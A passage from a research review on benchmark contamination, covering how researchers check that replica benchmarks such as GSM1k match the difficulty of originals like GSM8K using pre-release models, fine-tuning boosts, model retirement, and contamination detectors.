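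The standard prompt could also distort the pre-release check, because its five examples all come from GSM8K's training set. If GSM8K and GSM1k differ in style, those examples could help any model more on GSM8K, even one that had never seen it. Part of an old model's gap would then come from the prompt rather than from a difference in difficulty. But Pythia-12B's gap was larger with the neutral examples, at 1.9 points instead of 1.1, so the GSM8K examples can't explain why it did worse on GSM1k.

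### The test of the 50 published questions

Scale AI at first published only 50 of the GSM1k problems. Haimes and colleagues used the tests they had developed for Retro-Misconceptions to compare these 50 with the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set. They concluded that GSM1k was not similar enough to GSM8K to count as a retro-holdout.

The BERT classifier distinguished the 50 problems from GSM8K's slightly but significantly better than chance. The problems also differed from GSM8K's in how similar they were to one another. The two p-values for this difference were 3.02% and 98.7%, both outside the 5% to 95% range the team had required in its workshop paper.

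This seems to contradict the crowdworkers' results, since they could hardly pick out the new problems. But a trained classifier can use small regularities in wording or punctuation that people overlook. The crowdworkers also saw problems drawn from the whole replica, while Haimes and colleagues had only 50, which may not represent the rest. They report no scores for old models on those 50.

Some of the published examples in the sample also came from a non-final version of GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the list in the November 2024 version of their paper. The corrected list leaves out several problems, including one about a lender's debt-to-income ratio, and rewords others. For example, the new wording of a problem about listening to music albums avoids the missing apostrophe in "its Thursday". Haimes and colleagues had tested the uncorrected list, so some of what BERT detected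 may not be present in the final replica.

### The release of the full set

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all of GSM1k once three open models of different origins scored 95% on it, or by a fixed date if that came first. The deadline was the end of 2025 in early versions of the paper and June 2025 in the November 2024 version. Llama 3.1 405B was the only open model above 95% on Scale AI's leaderboard, which the company stopped updating in January 2025.

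The full set is now public on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, with a test set of more than 1,000 problems. The page gives no release date, so it is unclear whether the company met its deadline. The paper promised an MIT licence, which would let anyone copy and share the problems, but the licence field in the dataset's information file is empty. This may be why Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes GSM1k as not redistributable.

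Braun studies how to use a model's internal activity to detect contamination, which also requires a matched set of unseen questions. Braun discusses GSM1k as a possible source of these questions but notes that it only approximately matches GSM8K, and suggests checking the match with a classifier given only the text of the problems. This would repeat Haimes and colleagues' test with the final wording and about 24 times as many replica questions.

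As with Retro-Misconceptions, publication ends GSM1k's usefulness for measuring inflation in models trained later, because exposure to its questions would raise their GSM1k scores and shrink the gap with their GSM8K scores. Researchers can still use the old models to study GSM1k's difficulty, now question by question, and can check whether GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia-12B solved anything beyond the problems with the fewest steps.

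## Raising old models' scores by prompting and fine-tuning

The old models in the GSM8K check solved fewer than 8% of the problems, too few to judge how hard the replica was. For such cases, Haimes and colleagues suggest a capability boost, which is any technique that raises an old model's score, such as putting solved examples in the prompt or training the model further. Their own boosts were mild, but other researchers have since raised weak models' scores by 20 points or more. None of them tested whether an original benchmark and a replica were equally hard, so it is an inference that their methods would suit the difficulty check. Some of the methods would favour one benchmark over the other.

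### Why a boosted model should still score equally on both sets

In an appendix, Haimes and colleagues treat a model as a function that turns questions into answers. If two sets of questions are random samples from the same distribution, any function that doesn't depend on either sample has the same expected accuracy on both. A model with a longer prompt or extra training is still a function, so it should also score equally on both sets, apart from chance. A significant gap after either change is evidence that the sets differ.

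Raising an old model's score away from near zero makes a difference in difficulty easier to detect. Suppose GSM1k were 0.3 units harder than GSM8K on the Rasch scale. An old model that scores 5% on GSM8K would score about 3.7% on GSM1k, a gap of 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If prompting or fine-tuning raised the model's GSM8K score to 40%, it would score 33% on GSM1k, a gap of 3.6 standard errors, which the check would almost certainly detect.

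The argument holds only if researchers settle on the boost without using questions from either set. A prompt chosen because it worked well on the original doesn't meet this condition. Trying several boosts also doesn't give several independent tests, because they are all tested on the same questions.

### Solved examples and step-by-step answers

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. The examples show the model the task and what an answer should look like, but leave the model unchanged. In step-by-step prompting, the examples also include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before it answers.

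Prompting and fine-tuning do little to raise the old models' scores in the GSM8K check. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models with more than 100 billion parameters can solve complex tasks step by step after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia-12B are far smaller. Both of Scale AI's prompts already contained solved examples, and switching between them changed these models' GSM8K scores by less than 2 points.

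### Several attempts per question

Researchers can also let a model try each question several times. The effect depends on how they turn the attempts into a score.

The most generous rule counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, compares one guess with 100 guesses for a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. In the example above, the old model had a 5% chance of solving each original question and a 3.7% chance of solving each replica question. With ten independent attempts, it would solve 40% of the original and about 32% of the replica, so the gap would grow from just over 1 point to about 8. With 100 attempts, it would solve nearly every question in both sets, and the gap would shrink to less than 2 points.

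This calculation assumes that the model has the same chance on every question in a set. If it always solves one question in 20 and has no chance on the rest, extra attempts add nothing. The rule also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model guessing at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. On arithmetic problems, more attempts help most when the answer is a small whole number that the model might guess. A gap in scores could then come from the sizes of the answers rather than the difficulty of the reasoning.

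A majority vote takes the model's most frequent answer, so a lucky guess no longer counts. Voting raises the score on questions where the correct answer is the most common, even if the model gives it only 30% of the time. When a wrong answer is more common, as a popular falsehood may be on TruthfulQA, voting makes the model fail more consistently.

The GSM8K paper instead trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of many solutions. *TinyGSM* (2023) did the same, using GSM8K's training questions. Such a verifier has learned to judge solutions to problems like the original's, and may be worse at judging solutions to the replica's.

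### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, raises scores much more than prompting does. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on several sets of mathematics problems. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new solutions, reword questions, and create questions that give the answer and ask for a missing number. They did not train directly on GSM8K's test set. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved after fine-tuning.

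| Training data | Examples | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 |
| MATH training set (competition problems) | 7,500 | 13.8 |
| Questions rewritten from MATH | 155,000 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | 41.6 |
| Questions rewritten from GSM8K | 240,000 | 64.4 |
| Both rewritten sets (MetaMathQA) | 395,000 | 66.5 |

Training on questions from GSM8K's own training set helped far more than training on about the same number of competition problems. But the questions rewritten from MATH still added 20 points, so training questions don't have to resemble the original benchmark's to raise scores a lot.

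Some of the gain may have little to do with learning mathematics. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 7,473 solutions with wrong final answers, and it scored 43.6%, slightly more than after training on GSM8K's own solutions. They suggest that the wrong solutions helped because many of their intermediate steps were still correct, but the model may also have gained from learning to lay out a solution and finish with a number.

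LLaMA-2 is too recent to serve as a pre-release model for GSM8K. Evidence on older models comes from a study that gave many models the same training.

### Train-before-test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) investigated why newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and counted those trained before November 2023 as older. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

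The researchers suspected that newer models had simply practised these kinds of task more. To remove this advantage, they gave every model the same task-related training before measuring its score, a method now known as train-before-test. They went through each set of training data three times:

- For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks.
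- For GSM8K, they combined MetaMathQA with Orca-Math, another collection of mathematics problems. Together these contain about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens).

Afterwards, the older and newer models differed by only about half a point on either benchmark. The older models gained much more, and many went from chance to well above it.

In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the advantage themselves by training copies of the older models on the same data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

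The results for other benchmarks suggest how closely the training has to match the test. The table gives the newer models' lead before training and the size of the difference afterwards, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
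| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

For ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag, the models had trained on the MMLU data, so practice with the question format was enough. On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, the difference remained statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the difference after training fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

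Changing the scoring can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers scored MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag by the probability a model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter, the newer models had no significant lead. Much of their advantage on MMLU had come from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge. This scoring method is a simple way to avoid an artificially low score for an old model, provided its answer probabilities are available.

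The most useful result for the difficulty check is that extra training lets smaller models score above chance. Without it, the older models' MMLU accuracy began to rise at about the size of Pythia-6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about the size of Pythia-410M, which has 17 times fewer parameters. More of the old models could therefore be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty.

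Fine-tuning doesn't make an old model as strong as a current one. It equalized scores only between models trained with the same compute. Llama 3 8B used about 33 times as much training compute as Pythia-12B, by the researchers' formula (six times parameters times training tokens). Fine-tuning can familiarize Pythia with the task, but it can't make up for that difference in compute.

### What agreement between rankings adds

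In the follow-up paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal training makes different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They tested 61 models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. A single underlying factor also explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

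This gives some support to the Rasch curve's assumption that one ability determines a model's results. If old and new models differ mainly in that ability, the same questions are more likely to be hard for both. However, the analysis used each model's total score on each benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. Rankings also can't show whether a replica is harder, because the order can stay the same when every model loses points. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, every model lost points but the order barely changed.

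Training doesn't always work, either. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. They also left out most tasks that require a model to write its answer, partly because these are too hard for models as small as GPT-2. They kept two such tasks, including GSM8K.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and the choice can strongly affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned copies of one small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four collections. The copies' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points.

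Wang and Heckel's alternative uses the test questions themselves, with almost no answers. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format.
2. It practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers. For each question it produces 32 responses, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common answer.

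Changing the single example changed the results by less than 1 point. Wang and Heckel applied the method to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other teams had trained further on reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models went through the two stages, the gap nearly vanished, although the versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500.

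The difficulty check needs a rise like the one from under 1% to 40%, but an old model might not achieve it. The Llama model could probably do much of the mathematics already and failed because of the format. Rewarding the most common answer works only if that answer is often right. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for a small model on a test of medical diagnosis, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, and its accuracy was 25%. GPT-2's most common answer to a GSM8K problem would seldom be right, and one example could teach it the answer format but not arithmetic.

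The models in these experiments were also far newer than GSM8K and MATH, so some of the ability that training brought out could have been memorized answers, which a pre-release model would not have.

Wang and Heckel came closest to comparing an original with a replica when they tested models on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems. They reported only that the models ranked in nearly the same order on the two sets, both before and after the training, so the result doesn't show whether the altered problems were harder.

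### How a boost can bias the comparison

A pre-release model can learn from the original benchmark through training. For GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' train-before-test study used MetaMathQA, in which 240,000 of the 395,000 examples come from GSM8K's training questions. The same people wrote the training and test questions in the same style. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the training questions after GSM8K had become public, and may have been trained on the test set too. This was no problem for the study, which was meant to give all models equal practice. In the difficulty check, however, practice on GSM8K's style could raise an old model's score more on GSM8K than on GSM1k, making an equally hard replica look harder.

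Suppose fine-tuning on GSM8K's public training questions makes an old model score 5 points higher on the original than on the replica, although the two sets are equally hard. If a new model scores 10 points higher on the original, subtracting the old model's gap would give 5 points of inflation instead of 10. If the new model had gained equally from the training questions, the 5 points would estimate the effect of exposure to the test questions alone, but researchers would have to say that this is what they are measuring.

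Prompt examples can cause the same bias to a lesser degree if they come from only one of the sets, as they did in the checks on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

Running test-time reinforcement learning separately on the original and the replica would produce two different models. One might settle on wrong majority answers for many questions while the other didn't, so the gap between their scores would partly reflect differences in training. The larger set would also give its model more questions to train on.

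Boosting an old model's score can also hide a real difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. When OpenAI's GPT-3 models solved GSM8K problems, a calculator did the arithmetic whenever a model marked a calculation. If the replica's problems involved larger numbers, a calculator would remove much of the added difficulty for the old model, but a new model without one might still lose points.

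Finally, a boost may raise a score without helping the model solve harder questions. An old model might be able to solve the easier half of both sets but score only 10% because it writes four out of five of its answers in a form that the scoring software can't read. Training that fixes the format would raise its score to 50%, but the model still couldn't solve any of the harder half. Yu and colleagues' results show some sign of this limit, because their fine-tuned models still struggled with the longest third of GSM8K's questions.

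### A balanced design

The simplest way to avoid favouring either set is to train the old model on data that comes from neither set and has the same answer format as both. If the data is also older than the original, the model remains a pre-release model. For GSM8K, researchers could use the training set of MathQA, a 2019 dataset of mathematics word problems. Its questions are multiple-choice, so they would need to remove the options and have the model write out a solution. The part of MetaMathQA based on MATH is less suitable because GPT-3.5-Turbo generated it after GSM8K's release. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) notes that MetaMathQA lists the original question for each example, so researchers who used the dataset anyway could at least leave out everything based on GSM8K.

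If neutral data doesn't raise the score enough, researchers can add questions from both sets in equal numbers. They would train on half of each set and test on the other half. Wang and Heckel used a similar split to check their own method, training on 250 of the MATH500 problems and testing on the other 250. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. For GSM8K and GSM1k, with 1,319 and 1,205 questions, the procedure could be:

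1. Divide each set into two random halves, keeping closely related questions together.
2. Take 600 questions from the first half of each set, mix them, and train a copy of the old model on all 1,200.
3. Test this copy on the second half of each set and record the score gap.
4. Start again from the untrained model, swap the halves, and average the two gaps.

Without step 4, the test would use about 660 original and 600 replica questions, and the 95% margin of error for a model that scores near 50% would be about 5.5 points. With the halves swapped, every question is scored once, using a copy that has not trained on it. If the two copies are about equally able, the margin falls to 3.9 points, the same as for the full sets. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much noise the training adds.

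Training on equal numbers of original and replica questions may not raise scores on both sets equally. If the original is more repetitive than the replica, training on 600 of its questions helps more with the remaining ones. Researchers could test for this by training one copy of the model only on original questions and another only on the same number of replica questions. Suppose the first copy scores 42% on the original's test half and 34% on the replica's, and the second scores 39% and 37%. The gap between the original and the replica is 8 points for the first copy and 2 for the second. If familiarity helps equally in both directions, the average of 5 points is the difference in difficulty, and training on one set adds 3 points in that set's favour. A copy trained on both should then have a gap of about 5 points. A clearly different gap would suggest that one set's questions are better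 practice than the other's.

Twelve hundred questions may be too few to raise a very weak model's score. Yu and colleagues used more than six times as many to raise LLaMA-2-7B's score by 27 points, and that model was already stronger than Pythia-12B. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from neutral data, and the mixed questions would mainly teach the style of both sets. With sets as small as those in the TruthfulQA check, half the questions would teach the model almost nothing, so neutral data is the only realistic choice.

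Researchers should choose the training data, the number of passes and the scoring rule before they see either test score. Otherwise they could try different settings until the gap between the scores disappeared. Any validation set used to decide when to stop training should contain equal numbers of questions from the original and the replica. Researchers should repeat the check with several kinds of neutral data. The scores may vary widely, as they did for Wang and Heckel, but if the two benchmarks are equally hard, the gap should stay near zero each time.

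Comparing the old model's results before and after the training, grouped by number of solution steps, would show whether the training helped with longer problems or only with short ones.

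## Which models predate a benchmark and can still be run

All of these boosts need an old model that researchers can still run. Anyone can still download three of the five old models with scores on the TruthfulQA or GSM8K replicas, but OpenAI has almost certainly switched off the other two. The models that predate benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are much stronger, although the closed ones may be switched off before anyone writes a replica.

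### The five old models

TruthfulQA came out in September 2021 and GSM8K in October 2021. The table gives the dates of the old models.

| Model | Training cutoff | Released | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | December 2017 | 2019 | Downloadable |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2020 | 2022 | Downloadable |
| Pythia | 2020 | 2023 | Downloadable |
| Babbage-002 | 1 September 2021 | August 2023 | Shutdown set for 28 September 2026 |
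| Davinci-002 | 1 September 2021 | August 2023 | Shutdown set for 28 September 2026 |

GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia predate both benchmarks by at least eight months. The training cutoff for Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 is at most a few weeks before TruthfulQA. OpenAI's reference pages for the two models, *davinci-002* and *babbage-002*, both give the cutoff as 1 September 2021. Microsoft's page for cloud customers, *davinci-002*, says only that the training data is "up to Sep 2021".

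OpenAI's site may use the first of the month simply to mean "September 2021". If so, the training data could include text from TruthfulQA's first weeks online. Few copies of the questions would have spread by then, so the effect on scores was probably small. Still, two of the three old models that Haimes and colleagues used are certain to be pre-release models only if the first of the month is the exact date.

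Both models predate GSM8K on either reading, but OpenAI created the benchmark, so it had the questions before they were public. A publication date limits what outsiders could have trained on. For OpenAI's own models, researchers also need to know that the company kept the questions out of the training data.

### Stronger old models that nobody can run

Two better candidates, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, are no longer available. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists them as GPT-3.5 models with training data up to June 2021, before either benchmark was released. They were a generation newer than GPT-3 and would probably have scored further above the floor than any of the five models in the table. However, OpenAI released them in 2022, so researchers would have had to ask whether a later stage of training used newer text.

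OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 and the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, partly to make better use of its computing capacity. Haimes and colleagues had run their pilot less than two months earlier. By the time they and Scale AI published their finished replicas later that year, nobody outside OpenAI could test the withdrawn models on those replicas.

Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, which OpenAI introduced to replace the original GPT-3 models, lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in September 2025 that it would shut them down a year later, along with other old models whose use was declining. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that it had shut them down. Microsoft lists its own copies as retired on 27 January 2025.

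OpenAI restricted fine-tuning of these two models even earlier. From May 2026, it did not let organisations fine-tune its models unless they had done so before. A new team could still have prompted Davinci-002 that summer, but could not have given it the extra training that raises old models' scores most.

### Why companies retire closed models

A company that offers a model online has to reserve computing hardware for it, even if few people use it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Haimes and colleagues make the same point about maintenance costs and suggest that developers could give retired models to the open-source community.

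Developers now often retire closed models within a year or two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was available for 14 months. On 3 December 2026, the oldest Claude model in regular service was Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. OpenAI kept one version of GPT-4 available for more than three years, but it plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3, both released in 2025, on 11 December 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice.

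These lifetimes are too short for the difficulty check as researchers have done it so far. GSM1k appeared about two and a half years after GSM8K, and the paper on Retro-Misconceptions appeared about three years after TruthfulQA. Even if someone saved an old model's answers to the original, they would still have to run the model on the replica.

### Promises to preserve retired models

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the model can't be run without them. One reason the company gives is the value of comparing past models with current ones. The promise doesn't include public access, though Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, without giving a date.

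So far, Claude Opus 3 is the only model Anthropic has kept available after retiring it. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, which it intends to grant liberally. Opus 3 came out in March 2024, so it could help check a replica of any benchmark published since then. Anthropic chose it largely for its character and its popularity with users, and makes no similar commitment for other models.

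OpenAI does not promise on its retirement pages to preserve weights, but it tells developers that they can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date. User complaints can also delay a retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back after subscribers objected, and then set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Few people are likely to campaign for an obscure model like Davinci-002, whose main remaining use may be in research.

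To check difficulty, a company could run a replica once on an old model it has stored and publish the model's answer to each question, without reopening the model to everyone. No developer has announced such a service, and outsiders would have to trust the company to run the test properly.

### Why downloadable weights matter

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't switch off their copies, which is why GPT-2 still works after seven years. Researchers can also return to a downloaded model whenever they have a new question, such as which GSM1k problems Pythia-12B solved. They can fine-tune it and read the probability it gives to each answer.

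Downloaded weights also let a team control the settings. Haimes and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers less random than the usual default of 1. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that specifies a temperature, so a team could not repeat their procedure exactly through that API.

Downloadable weights can also provide better evidence of a cutoff than a developer's statement. If someone downloaded the weights before a benchmark's questions existed, the questions can't have influenced them, even if the developer never published a cutoff. Closed models don't provide this evidence, because outsiders can't check whether the company has changed the model while keeping its name.

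However, developers often keep their best models closed. Goldman (2025) reports that OpenAI released no language model with downloadable weights between GPT-2 and August 2025. GPT-2 is therefore the only OpenAI model that predates a 2021 benchmark and that researchers can still download. It solves fewer than 1% of GSM8K problems.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The floor effect should be a much smaller problem for recent benchmarks. OpenAI's open-weight models from August 2025 were built for reasoning and can serve as pre-release models for any benchmark written since then, and newer open models are even stronger.

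A team that publishes a benchmark today can first download several of these models in different sizes to cover a range of abilities. Someone who writes a replica two years later will then have old models that can answer many of the original's questions. New models will have improved by then, so old and new models may still differ in which questions are hard for them. On an easy benchmark, even the old models may score close to the maximum.

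Closed models can add to this collection until they are retired. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose training data ends in January 2026, are pre-release models for a benchmark published in February 2026. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Opus 4.7 before 16 April 2027, Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027 or Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. A team that wants to use all three should finish its replica by the middle of April 2027, about 14 months after the benchmark came out.

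### Training a new model on old text

For older benchmarks, researchers could train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. Economists did this with ChronoGPT, a family of models built to test forecasts without hindsight. Each version has seen only text from before the end of a particular year. GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia are looser, unintended examples, since their developers trained them on the Pile after it was already out of date.

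A version of ChronoGPT with a cutoff at the end of 2020 would count as a pre-release model for both TruthfulQA and GSM8K. But ChronoGPT models are only about as large as the biggest GPT-2, so they would probably do little better on GSM8K. The check needs a large model trained on old text with current methods.

Developers could train a model only on text from before a chosen date, but they would have to check the dates carefully. Owners edit web pages without changing their addresses, so a page from 2019 may now contain text from 2025. The safe way is to use copies that a web crawler saved before the chosen date. Ai2 began a week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026, some of which cover model training. Other teams could adapt this kind of material to build a date-limited model.

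The later stages of training are harder to limit by date. Developers often teach models mathematics using solutions written by newer models, as in MetaMathQA, and those newer models may have seen the benchmark. A strictly date-limited model would have to go without such solutions or use ones from another model with the same cutoff, so it would gain less from current methods than an ordinary new model does. For GSM8K, it could still learn from older collections of word problems such as MathQA, and its cutoff would be better documented than Davinci-002's.

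### What a cutoff date leaves open

A model can know a benchmark's subject matter well without having seen the benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by how the information reaches the model. Contamination is direct when the training data contains the questions themselves, even paraphrased or translated. An early enough cutoff rules this out. Contamination is derivative when the training data contains the material the questions were based on. The paper's example is a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but a model may have been trained on the reports.

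TruthfulQA is vulnerable to derivative contamination. For each question, it cites a source that supports the correct answer, such as a Wikipedia page. Many of these pages were online long before September 2021, so even the old models may have been trained on them.

The difficulty check is still valid if an old model has read the Wikipedia pages that TruthfulQA uses. Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. The same question separates inflation from difficulty in the score gap. A model could have read the Wikipedia pages even if nobody had published TruthfulQA, so the help it gets from them is not inflation. If the original uses well-known pages and the replica uses obscure ones, the replica is harder, and an old model that has read the well-known pages will do worse on it.

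A new model may have memorized far more of the well-known pages behind the original benchmark than an old one has. It would then lose more points on the replica, and researchers could mistake the effect of the memorized sources for inflation. They can reduce this risk by choosing sources for the replica that are as old and as widely copied as the original's.

A model can also find a benchmark's answers by searching the web during the test, even if the benchmark was published after the model's cutoff. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. GPT-2 could not search the web, but the pre-release models for a 2026 benchmark may be agents that routinely do. Such an agent could find the original's answers online but not the replica's, which would make an equally hard replica look harder. Researchers should turn off web access for both old and new models.

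### Close equivalents of the questions

Training data can also contain questions that mean the same as a benchmark question but share few words with it, which researchers call soft contamination. Some of these are reworded copies, while others come from people who had the same idea independently. A search of a sample of the training data for Olmo 3, one of Ai2's models, found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. It also found equivalents for 76% of the problems from the contest site Codeforces, which are harder.

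Equivalent problems that appeared before the original's release affect an old model the way source material does. If the original's writers chose common problems and the replica's writers had to choose rarer ones, the old model will have seen more problems like the original's in training. The difficulty check can detect the effect of this if the model can learn from those problems.

Newer models may have seen close equivalents of questions in both the original and the replica, which raises both scores but barely changes the gap between them. An experiment with Olmo 3 shows how large this gain can be. Researchers trained the model on one half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves, so the unseen half served as a perfect replica. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

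| Benchmark | Before training | Half used in training | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training raised the score by about 22 points, but comparing the two halves would show less than 1 point of inflation. On MBPP, the gap between the halves was 14 points, close to the 17 points the model had gained. The researchers also trained the model on rewritten MuSR questions, and its scores on both halves rose by about 20 points. Its score on similar detective puzzles from another source hardly changed, so it had not become much better at such reasoning in general.

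Pre-release models can't reveal such a gain, even with a perfect replica, because they show only whether the two sets are equally hard.

### Why contamination detectors can't replace a documented cutoff

If a test could show that a recent model had never seen the original benchmark, researchers could use that model in place of an old one and would have many more models to choose from. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three leading tests of this kind on 25 models. The tests gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%), compared with about half for random guessing.

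The methods fail for different reasons:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** measures whether a model finds the suspect questions more familiar than a reference set that it has never seen. It was right in 28 of 32 tests on Pythia models, for which the researchers had well-matched reference sets. On three Olmo 2 models, it wrongly reported training on parts of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, probably because the reference questions differed in style or difficulty.
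- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** has another language model write the reference set. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, that model's writing was easy to tell from the real thing, and the detector was right in 12 of the 32 Pythia tests. With far more text, it was right in 23.
- **CoDeC** checks whether showing a model one example from a dataset makes it less confident about the others, which can be a sign of memorization. It reported contamination in all 32 Pythia tests, although the models had trained on only half of the sets.

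LLM Dataset Inference, the most accurate of these detectors on Pythia, needs a second set of questions that matches the original. The purpose of the difficulty check is to find out whether the replica is such a set. Researchers could use the replica as the reference set anyway, but if it differed from the original, the detector might mistake the difference for contamination.

Missed contamination is a greater danger when the aim is to find clean models. LLM Dataset Inference did not detect that seven medical models had trained on questions from MedQA-USMLE, which is based on US medical licensing exams. Researchers who relied on it to choose their "old" models might have accepted all seven. An inflated score on the original could then have made an equally hard replica look harder.

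Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025, is far stronger than Pythia and would be very useful for checking GSM1k if it were known not to have trained on GSM8K's test questions. Google hasn't fully disclosed its training data, however. Of the recent model families that Zarzecki and colleagues tested with LLM Dataset Inference, only Gemma 3 showed no sign of training on GSM8K's training questions, and they infer that Google probably didn't use them. That result doesn't cover the test questions, which the check depends on. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such detectors can supplement clear records of what a model was trained on but can't replace them.

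## Judging difficulty without pre-release models

When no old model is strong enough to be useful, researchers can control for difficulty by asking people to rate the questions, training a baseline system on each dataset, or comparing questions dated before and after a model's cutoff. These methods avoid the floor effect that makes old models uninformative, but their own errors can be just as large. In the best-studied case, a replica of ImageNet, people's ratings suggested that the new images were slightly easier than the originals, yet models scored about 12 points lower on them, mostly because of how the researchers had used the ratings.

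### Matching images by people's ratings

To build the replica, Recht and colleagues collected about 208,000 candidate images from Flickr. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images with a class name, such as "African elephant", and asked them to tick every image that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it, which is a rough sign of how easy the image is to recognise. The team mixed original ImageNet images into the grids so that the same workers judged both sets.

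"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" measured an image's difficulty by its selection frequency, the share of workers who said the image showed its class. For each of the 1,000 classes, it sorted the original images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. The matching was done separately for each class because some classes confuse people more than others do. For example, workers often took "nail", the metal fastener, to mean a fingernail.

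They also drew two easier sets from the same candidates. The table compares all three with the original images, whose average selection frequency was 71%.

| New set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| Only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

In the middle row, workers accepted the new images far more often than the originals, but models still did worse on the new ones. Either the new images were harder in some way that the ratings didn't measure, or the ratings were too high.

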